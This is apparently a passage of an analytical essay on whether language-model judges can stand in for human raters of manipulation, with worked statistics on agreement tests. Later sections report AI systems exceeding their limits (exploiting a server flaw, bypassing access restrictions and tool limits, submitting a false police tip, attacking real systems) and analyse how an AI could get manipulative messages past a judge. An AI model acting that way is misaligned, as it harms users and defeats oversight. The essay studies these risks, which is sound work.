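The best-known labels for kappa come from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called a kappa of up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They illustrated the labels with two neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis, and admitted that the divisions were "clearly arbitrary". Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80. These cut-offs come from a rule he and his colleagues used in a 1969 study of violence on television. He also warned that the right level depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be.

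Landis and Koch set their thresholds to describe agreement between doctors, and Krippendorff set his to decide whether data were reliable enough to analyse. None of them was asking whether a machine could replace a rater, and their thresholds are poorly suited to ambiguous cases.

Suppose every message in a test splits people 70/30, with half the messages leaning towards "manipulative" and half the other way. As before, two people agree 58% of the time, and the best possible model agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.16 between two people and 0.40 between the model and a person. On Landis and Koch's scale, even the best possible model would therefore have only "fair" agreement, which is below "moderate".

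Now suppose people all agree on every message, half of the messages are manipulative, and a model mislabels 9% of each half. Its kappa is 0.82, which counts as "almost perfect" agreement, although it makes mistakes that none of the people made. A threshold that is too high to reach on ambiguous cases can therefore still be too low for clear ones.

### Leaving out one rater at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, replaced the fixed number with a contest between the model and each human rater. At least three people and the model label the same cases, usually 50 to 100 of them. The researcher then takes these steps:

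1. Leave out one rater, say Ana. For each message, find the share of the other raters who gave the same label as Ana, and the share who gave the same label as the model.
2. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as Ana's, and how often Ana's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract a margin, ε, from Ana's percentage, because a model's labels are so much cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the raters are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled (such as trained students), and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers.
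4. Use a t-test to check whether the model's percentage is significantly higher than Ana's reduced one. If it is, the model beats Ana.
5. Do the same for every other rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The margin allows a model to beat Ana even if it matches the other raters less well than she does, so the test shows only that the model is not much worse than she is.

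Whether a model passes depends heavily on the margin. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments on ten datasets, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with a margin above 0.3, and nearly every model failed with a margin below 0.05. They say researchers can justify a different margin by how serious mistakes would be, but their suggested values depend on the type of rater. Someone screening messages for manipulation might want a small margin even if the raters are expensive professors.

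Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) used the test in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* to justify having Gemini 3 Flash score how well models answer questions that contain false assumptions.

### A worked example

Suppose three crowdworkers and a model say whether each of 100 messages is manipulative. The table groups the messages by the labels they received.

| Ana | Ben | Cleo | Model | Messages |
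|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | 30 |
| no | no | no | no | 32 |
| no | no | no | yes | 8 |
| no | yes | yes | yes | 2 |
| no | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| yes | no | yes | yes | 7 |
| yes | no | yes | no | 2 |
| no | no | yes | no | 12 |
| no | no | yes | yes | 4 |

The first comparison leaves out Ana and checks her labels and the model's against Ben's and Cleo's. Ben and Cleo agree with Ana and not with the model on the eight messages in the third row, so the model loses those. They agree with the model and not with Ana on the two messages in the fourth row, so the model wins those. The other 90 are ties. The model is therefore at least as good as Ana on 92 messages, and Ana is at least as good as the model on 98, which gives her a lead of 0.06.

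To get the standard error, score each loss as 1, each win as −1 and each tie as 0, and divide the standard deviation of these scores by √100:

$$\sqrt{\frac{(8 + 2) - 100 \times 0.06^2}{99}} \Big/ \sqrt{100} = 0.031$$

With the crowdworker margin of 0.1, t is (0.06 − 0.10) / 0.031 = −1.28. The same steps for Ben and Cleo give the rest of this table.

| Left out | Model wins | Model loses | Rater's lead | Standard error | t | p | Limit for p | Does the model beat them? |
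|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo | 12 | 8 | −0.04 | 0.045 | −3.13 | 0.001 | 0.009 | Yes |
| Ben | 7 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.039 | −2.31 | 0.011 | 0.018 | Yes |
| Ana | 2 | 8 | 0.06 | 0.031 | −1.28 | 0.10 | 0.027 | No |

The p-value limits are corrected for running three tests. Dividing 0.05 by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 gives 0.027. The smallest p-value is compared with a third of 0.027, the next with two thirds, and the largest with the full 0.027. The model beats two of the three raters, so it passes. It would beat all three with a margin of 0.15 and none with a margin of 0.05.

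All eight of the model's losses are messages that every rater judged innocent. There were 40 such messages, so the model wrongly flagged a fifth of them. If all eight mention guilt, the model may be crudely treating any mention of guilt as manipulation, yet it still passed the test.

None of the nine split messages on which the model sided with the lone dissenter counted as a loss. With three raters and a yes/no question, a model can lose only on unanimous messages. If the two remaining raters disagree, any label matches exactly one of them, so the result is a tie. A fourth rater would help, because siding with one person against three would then count as a loss.

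Calderon and colleagues recommend comparing models by how often each does at least as well as the left-out rater. Ties also inflate this figure. The model scores 92% here, but the expected score for a coin flip on the same messages is 65%.

### Putting the model on the panel

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label many of the same cases, which crowdworkers often don't do. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement by pooling each message's labels without tracking who gave them. They draw a random sample of messages, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each. They calculate alpha, replace one of the three labels at random with the model's, and calculate alpha again. They repeat this hundreds of times and pass the model if the replacement increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by no more than 10% in at least 95% of the samples.

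In the invented table, the three people disagree on 20% of pairs, against 49.6% expected by chance, so alpha is 1 − 0.200/0.496 = 0.597. When the model replaces one person at random, the average disagreement is 20.7%, against 50.0% by chance, and alpha is 0.586. This fall of about 0.010 is well within the margin of 0.1 × (1 − 0.597) = 0.040. But with only 100 messages, the standard error of the comparison is about 0.05, so a much larger fall is also plausible. The model would therefore almost certainly fail this test, although it passed the other one on the same labels.

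Real data produce such conflicts too. Omar and colleagues compared the two tests on nine datasets, and the tests agreed on 68 of 94 combinations of model and dataset. They differed most on two datasets where people's alpha was only 0.20. On irony, AltRA-Test passed nine models and the alternative annotator test passed none. On the safety of chatbot conversations, AltRA-Test passed four and the other test passed nine. Nobody knows which verdicts were right, because neither dataset has correct answers to check against.

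Omar and colleagues checked their test on photographs with known contents. It passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. People agreed closely about the photographs (alpha was 0.88), so this is good evidence that the test works on clear cases. The evidence for harder tasks comes from simulations in which each case had a correct answer. With 200 cases, the test passed 98% of models that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate.

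Across 20 datasets and 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, 35% of model-dataset combinations passed with the standard prompt and 47% with the best prompt for each. No model passed on ratings of how persuasive an argument was. People's alpha on these ratings was 0.31, and putting Gemini 3.1 Pro on the panel reduced it to 0.06. Random labels, drawn in the same proportions as people's, would have reduced it only to about 0.10, because one in three pairs of raters would still be two people. Gemini may have judged the arguments differently from people, or it may only have used a different part of the seven-point scale, which would lower alpha but not a correlation.

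### How many people is a model worth?

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, express a model's performance as a number of people. They score the model against one randomly chosen rater per case, then do the same for another rater and for the combined judgement of two raters, three raters and so on. The model's rater equivalence is the size of the smallest panel that does at least as well. In one example, it is 1.96, meaning the model is as good as a panel with two people on 96% of the cases and one on the rest.

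In the invented table, the model agrees with Ana on 84 messages, with Ben on 78 and with Cleo on 75, an average of 79%. Pairs of people agree on 86, 79 and 75, an average of 80%. On average, the model therefore agrees with a person slightly less often than another person does.

Resnick and colleagues score a model against one rater at a time because a majority vote hides how divided people are. They recommend scoring it against the true answer instead when one exists and is all that matters. This may be the case when the person who made a request can say what they meant.

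Describing a model as equivalent to a number of people can make its performance sound more impressive than it is. On messages that split people 70/30, one person agrees with another 58% of the time, the majority vote of three people does so 61% of the time, and that of nine people 66%. A model equivalent to nine people is only eight percentage points above a model equivalent to one, so a small error in measuring a model's agreement can greatly change the estimated number of people.

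A model can also get a high agreement score while making mistakes on clear cases. In the earlier example of 60 unanimous messages and 40 that split people 70/30, one person agrees with another on 83.2% of messages, and a majority vote of three people agrees with another person on 84.5%. A model that gave the majority answer on every split message but got four of the unanimous ones wrong would score 84%. That score would be equivalent to a vote of about 2.6 people, although no person made those four mistakes.

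These figures use majority votes, which are a poor way to combine labels. Resnick and colleagues show that combining labels poorly makes panels look worse and so makes the model look better. They recommend combining the labels into a probability, using the patterns of labels on other cases. Researchers also need more raters per case than the largest panel they hope to measure, because one rater provides the labels to score against. With three raters per case, the largest possible panel has two people.

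### When the raters are weak

Inconsistent raters can make the alternative annotator test either harder or easier to pass. If Ben and Cleo label messages almost at random, it is hard to tell whether Ana or the model is closer to them, so the test often cannot establish that the model is good enough. But the model only has to do about as well as Ana, which is easier if she is unreliable too. In simulations by Calderon and colleagues, a model exactly as unreliable as the raters passed with a margin of 0.2 after fewer than 50 cases, but not with margins below 0.1. They advise researchers to report how well the raters agree, and to use a small margin and more cases if agreement is low. They also warn that someone could deliberately choose weak raters to help a model pass.

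AltRA-Test has a similar problem because its margin grows as people disagree more. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that gave random labels never passed when people's alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed in 6% to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in most runs below that. They recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The crowdworkers who applied OpenAI's specification in *SpecEval* had an average kappa of 0.07, so passing on labels like theirs would be little evidence that a model can stand in for a human rater. The rankings of manipulative answers that Eshuijs and colleagues collected had an alpha of 0.23, just above the recommended minimum.

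When a label is rare, a model can pass the alternative annotator test without ever detecting it, even if the human raters are good. Suppose three crowdworkers agree perfectly that four messages out of 100 are manipulative, and a model labels every message as not manipulative. The model loses to each rater on four messages and ties on 96, so each rater's lead is 0.04, with a standard error of 0.020. With a margin of 0.1, t is −3.05 and p is about 0.0015, which is low enough for the model to beat all three raters and pass. It would fail AltRA-Test, because the raters' alpha is 1, which makes the margin zero.

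Calderon and colleagues compared models with experts who rated whether summaries were consistent with the original articles. The experts gave 89% of the summaries the top score. Mistral 7B passed the test for replacing a human rater because it also gave nearly every summary the top score. Other models gave the top score only about 30% of the time and did much worse. To address this problem, the researchers propose giving more weight to cases with rare labels.

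### Passing overall but failing in part

A single verdict can cover both tasks that a model does well and tasks it does badly. In one dataset that Calderon and colleagues used, experts answered ten questions about the emotional support that chatbots and people gave to queer teenagers, such as whether a reply was sensitive. GPT-4o passed when Calderon and colleagues pooled the questions. When they tested each question separately, every model failed on four of the ten, often those that required emotional intelligence or an understanding of the context. Each question had only about a tenth of the data, so some failures may reflect uncertainty rather than poor judgement. Still, a researcher who saw only the pooled result would not know which answers to check.

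A model can also match most people while misrepresenting a minority. Omar and colleagues simulated a large group and a small group of raters with different views, and a model that ignored the small group usually passed. They then looked for this problem in the chatbot safety data, in which 123 people had labelled every conversation. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group when they divided the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others.

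These failures were narrow, and running 13 tests on a model makes at least one failure more likely. Latinx raters also agreed with one another more than any other group did, so the margin was smallest for them. The results are a reason to collect more labels from that group, but they are weak evidence that the models misjudge what its members consider unsafe.

Models also score better on both tests when they side with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always gives the majority vote does at least as well as every left-out rater on every case. In 49 of the 71 combinations that passed AltRA-Test with the standard prompt, adding the model raised agreement. Favoring the majority is useful if a researcher wants one label per message, but it hides disagreement if the goal is to find which messages divide people. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version in which a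 model also fails if it raises agreement too much. This version needs far more data. Even with 300 cases, only about half of the simulated models that were exactly as reliable as people passed.

For manipulation, experts and laypeople may be the most important groups to test separately, since they hardly agreed on Google DeepMind's borderline replies. AltRA-Test would require about 100 messages, each with at least three labels from each group. If a model passed with the experts but failed with the laypeople, researchers could use it in place of another expert, but they would still need laypeople to learn what ordinary users consider manipulative.

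## Is that agreement enough to rest an AI's goals on?

A model could be good enough to label data but not good enough to define an AI's goals. If a model replaces a human rater and mislabels a message, the researchers have one wrong label in their data, but if an AI relies on the same judgement to decide what to write, somebody receives the message. The AI also produces the cases it judges, and it may choose among thousands of them.

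### The case for yes

Older proposals for safe AI had to explain how programmers would define a word like "manipulation" in code, and nobody knew how. A language model learns the word from the way people use it. It also seems to learn what people want when they write. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, used messages in which people share something they made, such as a birdhouse. Some writers sound proud and want admiration, while others ask for blunt criticism, but the messages end in the same words. Kwon trained a probe, a simple program that looks for patterns in a model's internal activity, to tell the two kinds apart. It was 99% accurate on two models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

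In a harder version, the writers only hinted at what they wanted. They mentioned that the object was a birthday present for their mother, which suggests they wanted admiration, or that it was going in their portfolio, which suggests they wanted criticism. The probe was 87% to 95% accurate across six models, compared with 65% for a program that used only which words appeared.

Users can also correct an AI that misreads them. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd suggests telling the AI to be honest about its intentions and to predict the results of a major request before carrying it out. The user would then hear about many misreadings before they did any harm.

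Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, adds that an AI that follows instructions can tolerate errors that would ruin a more ambitious design. He accepts that if developers gave an AI their best description of human values and let it reshape the world to fit, even a small mistake in the description could be disastrous, because the AI would pursue the mistake as hard as everything else. An AI that follows instructions can work without a complete description of what is good, because it needs to do what the user asked and to reject actions such as deceiving people, resisting shutdown or seizing power.

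Carlsmith wants such an AI to check whether each action follows the instructions, not to maximise instruction-following over time. Similarly, a person with a strict rule against lying won't tell one lie today, even if refusing will lead them to tell five later.

Carlsmith compares the AI to software that recognises pictures of cats. The software classifies some pictures differently from people, who also disagree with one another about a few, and a deliberately altered picture can fool it. It is still useful if it is right about enough of the pictures it receives. Similarly, a model could be safe even if its concept of manipulation differs from people's in strange cases, as long as those cases rarely arise or do little damage. Whether this holds depends on what the AI can do. Carlsmith has in mind moderately capable AIs that could help to make later ones safe, and calls it "extremely dangerous"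 to rely on smarter-than-human AIs turning down power if their motives are strange.

The case also depends on the AI accepting correction, which Herd no longer takes for granted. An AI whose top priority is its latest instruction has a reason to prevent the next one, which could stop it from finishing a task such as fetching coffee. Herd suggests attaching a ranked list of standing orders to every instruction: shut down if told to, then stay open to new instructions, then do the current task. Herd admits this feels like a clumsy hack, but thinks developers might well try it.

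### People's goals can change

Correction works best when users know what they want and the AI has misread it. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that what people want is often unsettled and open to influence. Good advice and manipulation both change people's goals, and Byrnes has found no principled way to separate them.

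Byrnes thinks people separate manipulation from instruction by tracing an action back to someone's free will. If Bob deceives someone about what a button does and they press it, the press seems to come from Bob's will, not theirs. But everyone's wishes have causes, such as hunger, upbringing and other people's arguments. The better an AI can predict how these causes will affect someone, the less sense it will make to the AI to treat some of their choices as purely their own.

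People also tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't, and those who get good at influencing others usually think of themselves as inspiring. Byrnes worries that an AI with some aim of its own could likewise gradually shift what people find acceptable while regarding each step as helpful advice.

Several possible definitions of manipulation fail. An AI could avoid changing people's goals, but even a true fact can change what someone wants to do. It could aim for whatever the person would conclude after unlimited reflection, but Byrnes has no idea how to train a brain-like AI to do that, and doubts that reflection always leads to one answer. It could provide information without caring what the person ends up believing. Byrnes thinks this matches people's intuitions fairly well but would make the AI bad at explaining anything difficult. A good teacher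 notices where a student is confused and keeps trying until the student understands.

Herd replied that the problem has no perfect solution but may have a fairly easy one that is good enough. Deciding what counts as manipulation takes a judgement call, which people can make. Users could tell the AI to avoid anything they would consider manipulative and to report borderline cases. In an example from the discussion, an AI that likes pink ponies tells its user that it plans to keep presenting futures in ways that make ponies look wonderful. The user can then allow or forbid this. If someone with that choice still ends up wanting a future full of ponies, Herd thinks they probably like it a lot.

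The other participant doubted that users would get such a clear choice. An AI that wanted ponies might steer them away from asking the question, or arrange its plans so that an honest answer sounded harmless. Users might also approve each step and end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. Their approval at the end would prove little, since successful brainwashing also produces approval.

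People's judgements are still useful if Byrnes's argument is right. Nearly everyone can agree about Bob and the button without a theory of free will, and a concept with unclear borders can still rule out a lot. Byrnes is writing about brain-like AI, and declines to comment on whether learning from human judgement would be enough for language models. But the argument does affect whom researchers should ask, and when. If Irving's guilt trip works, Tonya may later call it good advice, so her opinion before she reads the message, or the opinion of someone Irving isn't trying to influence, is better evidence.

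### Manipulation that people miss

Outside raters can miss manipulation too, and a model that agrees with them may miss the same cases. Suppose a test contains 100 manipulative messages and 100 innocent ones, and the raters recognise all the innocent ones but miss 20 of the manipulative ones. A model that misses the same 20 agrees with the raters on all 200 messages. A model that labels all 200 correctly agrees with them on only 180, so it scores lower. An AI that relied on the first model would treat those 20 manipulative messages as harmless.

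The danger is real because influence can work without people noticing it, as it apparently did in the shopping study.

Giving raters more information should help. Researchers can tell them what instructions the AI had, which of its claims were false and what it told other users. The standard would then be what people call manipulative when they know what the AI is doing. This suits Herd's proposal, in which the AI is supposed to tell its user about borderline cases.

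A model might also detect manipulation that the raters miss. It learned about manipulation from a vast range of writing, including accounts by people who worked out afterwards how someone had fooled them. Researchers could test this by having one panel label only the messages and another label them with the hidden facts. If a model that saw only the messages agreed more with the informed panel than with the other, it would be detecting signs of manipulation that ordinary readers miss.

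Even informed raters would struggle to detect influence that shows up only across many readers. If a slight rewording changes the mind of one reader in 50, nobody can see that by reading one message. Researchers would have to show each wording to a large group and compare what the groups believed afterwards.

### Searching for the judge's mistakes

Suppose Irving asks an AI to persuade Tonya to keep her promise without manipulating her. The AI considers 10,000 possible messages, of which 1,000 are manipulative, and a model judge checks them all. The judge mislabels 2% of the manipulative messages and 2% of the others. Its kappa against the correct labels is 0.90, which counts as almost perfect on Landis and Koch's scale.

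The judge rejects 180 of the 9,000 innocent messages and passes 20 of the 1,000 manipulative ones, so 8,840 messages remain. If the AI sent one of these at random, the chance that it was manipulative would be 20 / 8,840, or about 0.2%.

But the AI has a reason to send the most persuasive message that the judge will pass. Suppose the judge stays 98% accurate, and the persuasiveness of each kind of message follows a bell curve with the same spread. If manipulative messages are no more persuasive on average, the chance of sending one is still 0.2%. It rises to about 6% if they are one standard deviation more persuasive on average, and to about 52% if they are two.

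More searching also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If one message in ten is manipulative and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chances are:

| Messages the AI considers | Manipulative messages among them | Chance that the judge passes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2% |
| 100 | 10 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 87% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | Almost 100% |

Training can have the same effect as searching. If developers reward an AI whenever it succeeds and the judge approves, they will also reward any manipulation that the judge misses. The judge's mistakes may also follow a pattern. A judge that learned from people may miss the tactics that people miss, and some of those may be especially effective.

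The size of the problem depends on how well manipulation works and how well the AI can predict what will work. Appeals to guilt may not have helped in the charity study, and the models tested on PUPPET were poor at predicting whose beliefs would change. An AI with those limitations would gain less from a large search, but a more capable AI may not have them.

The other participant in the pony discussion argued that an AI can end up exploiting a manipulation detector by choosing actions that influence the user without setting it off. Herd replied that this misdescribes an AI that follows instructions. If such an AI really wants to avoid manipulating people, it will use all its intelligence to check whether it is doing so, and it would have to fool itself to get past that check. But the AI in the 10,000-message example only picks the most persuasive message that the judge passes, without ever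 trying to deceive the judge.

Herd's reply is more convincing for an AI that thinks of a few messages and considers each one carefully, which is closer to Carlsmith's idea of judging actions one by one. With ten messages, the judge would let a manipulative one through only 2% of the time. A second judge could also help, but only if it made different mistakes. If it independently missed 2% of manipulative messages, fewer than one of the 20 would remain on average, but if it shared half of the first judge's mistakes, at least ten would remain.

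A related worry is that an AI forbidden to lie will find another harmful method that stops just short of lying. Carlsmith considers this most serious when an AI has many ways to get what it wants. Developers should therefore limit what the AI can do as well as try to give it good motives.

### Knowing what someone meant and doing it

Even a perfect understanding of what people mean would not protect anyone if the AI ignored it. For example, the models that handed over a single gold ring could say that the user wanted more than one.

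Kwon found a milder version of this problem. The probe distinguished people who wanted admiration from people who wanted criticism in all six models, but three of the models withheld feedback from people who only wanted admiration just 57% to 65% of the time, compared with 82% to 93% for the other three. Human raters who did not know the purpose of each reply agreed well on which ones offered unrequested feedback (Fleiss' kappa = 0.76), so the result does not depend on an unusual way of scoring.

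AIs have also taken unwanted actions on real computer systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of case. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get past the limits of its web tool. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

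Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia. Most people given that job would see that they should not practise on a police form. The action alone cannot show whether Haiku failed to understand this or understood it and submitted the tip anyway.

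An experiment Anthropic described in September 2026 comes closer to separating the two. It followed incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked. Mythos clearly had a reason to check whether the people who set the exercise would want it to stop, though recognising a possible harm is not quite the same as knowing that they would. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack.

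Herd's original claim was only about understanding, but there is some evidence that engineers can separately make an AI act on what it understands. In Kwon's study, after researchers adjusted one model's internal activity, 98% of its replies respected a wish for admiration, up from 65%. The adjustment was crude, since it could also make the model ignore an explicit request for criticism. Explicitly instructing the model to respect the wish worked about as well. Carlsmith complains that people who worry about AI treat its bad behaviour in new situations as evidence and ignore its good behaviour, which is much more common. That is a reasonable complaint about the overall picture, but how reassuring the good behaviour is depends on how much damage the exceptions can do.

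### Ability or internal model?

On one view, a language model would understand manipulation if it could recognise new examples, explain them, identify what would change the verdict, and avoid manipulating people. On another view, these abilities are only signs of understanding, which consists in having an internal representation of the features that make influence manipulative and using it to produce the answers.

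A program that stored every message in a test with the majority's verdict would get a perfect score. It would have no internal model of manipulation. It would also be unable to recognize manipulation, but nobody would discover that inability until they gave it a new message.

If the messages are new to the model, a high agreement score is good evidence that it can label messages like those in the test. An AI that avoids manipulation also has to write messages and predict their effects.

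Agreement is weaker evidence of an internal model, because different processes, including a crude rule about guilt, can produce the same labels. Cases designed to separate those processes, such as the ones in which a rule's wording conflicted with its purpose, are more informative.

Probes examine a model's internal activity directly, but they show only what information is there, not whether the model uses it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an open model from OpenAI move around a small grid, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Before the model started reasoning about a move, probes could be used to determine with 100% accuracy whether it had the key, and to locate the model to within one square 95.5% of the time.

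When the researchers forced the model to move before reasoning, its choices fitted poorly with what it seemed to know. They estimated how much the model valued each square, then calculated how much value it lost by not choosing the best move given that knowledge. When the model reasoned before moving, the average loss fell from 0.467 to 0.268, even though its location was then harder to read with the probes. In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though it had correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

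A user ultimately cares about the ability, but tests can only sample it. Evidence about the internal model helps predict what the AI will do in situations nobody has tested.

### What an adequate standard would need

A standard for an AI's goals should treat clear and contested cases differently. On clear cases, the model should make almost no mistakes. Herd's intuition is that one failure in a thousand is far too many. To be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below that, researchers would need to see it get about 3,000 randomly chosen clear cases right in a row. Contested cases have no single right answer, so the model should predict roughly how people would divide on them.

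The model's verdicts should also stay the same when a case is reworded, but GPT-4's verdicts on the insurance items often changed. An AI that describes its own plans to a judge like that could get many of them approved by trying different descriptions, whether or not it meant to mislead.

Researchers should also test the judge against a search. They could have an AI look for the most persuasive messages that the judge will pass, then ask informed people how many of those messages are manipulative. Repeating this with larger searches would show how quickly the judge's protection weakens as the search grows. Google DeepMind's challenge set could not show this because it contained only replies that an earlier judge had flagged, and the dangerous messages are the ones the judge passes.

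One round of testing may not be enough. Herd points out that an AI with memory can reason about what its goals mean and remember its conclusions. Its idea of manipulation could match people's when developers release it and differ a year later.

Accuracy also counts passing a manipulative message and withholding an innocent one as equal mistakes. Suppose the first does 20 times as much harm as the second. If one judge reviews 1,000 messages and wrongly passes 20 manipulative ones, and another reviews the same messages and wrongly withholds 20 innocent ones, both are 98% accurate, but the first judge does 20 times as much harm.

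The same costs can determine when the AI should stop and ask. Let $p$ be the probability that the user would consider a message manipulative. If withholding an innocent message costs 1 unit, the average costs are:

$$\text{send: } 20p \qquad \text{withhold: } 1 - p \qquad \text{ask: } 0.2$$

where 0.2 is an assumed cost for the user's time. Sending is cheapest when $p$ is below 1%, and withholding is cheapest when $p$ is above 80%. In between, the AI should ask. If it knows nothing special about the user, its best estimate of $p$ is the share of people who would call the message manipulative, so it needs to know how people divide. An AI that predicts only the majority's answer would send a message that 45% of people consider manipulative without asking anyone.

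Questions can also mislead. Irving might approve "Shall I remind Tonya of her promise?" and reject "Shall I make Tonya feel guilty?", even though both could describe the same message. If he wants to manipulate her, he is also the wrong person to rely on. To protect Tonya, the AI would have to apply a standard she would accept, even when Irving is the user who can correct it.
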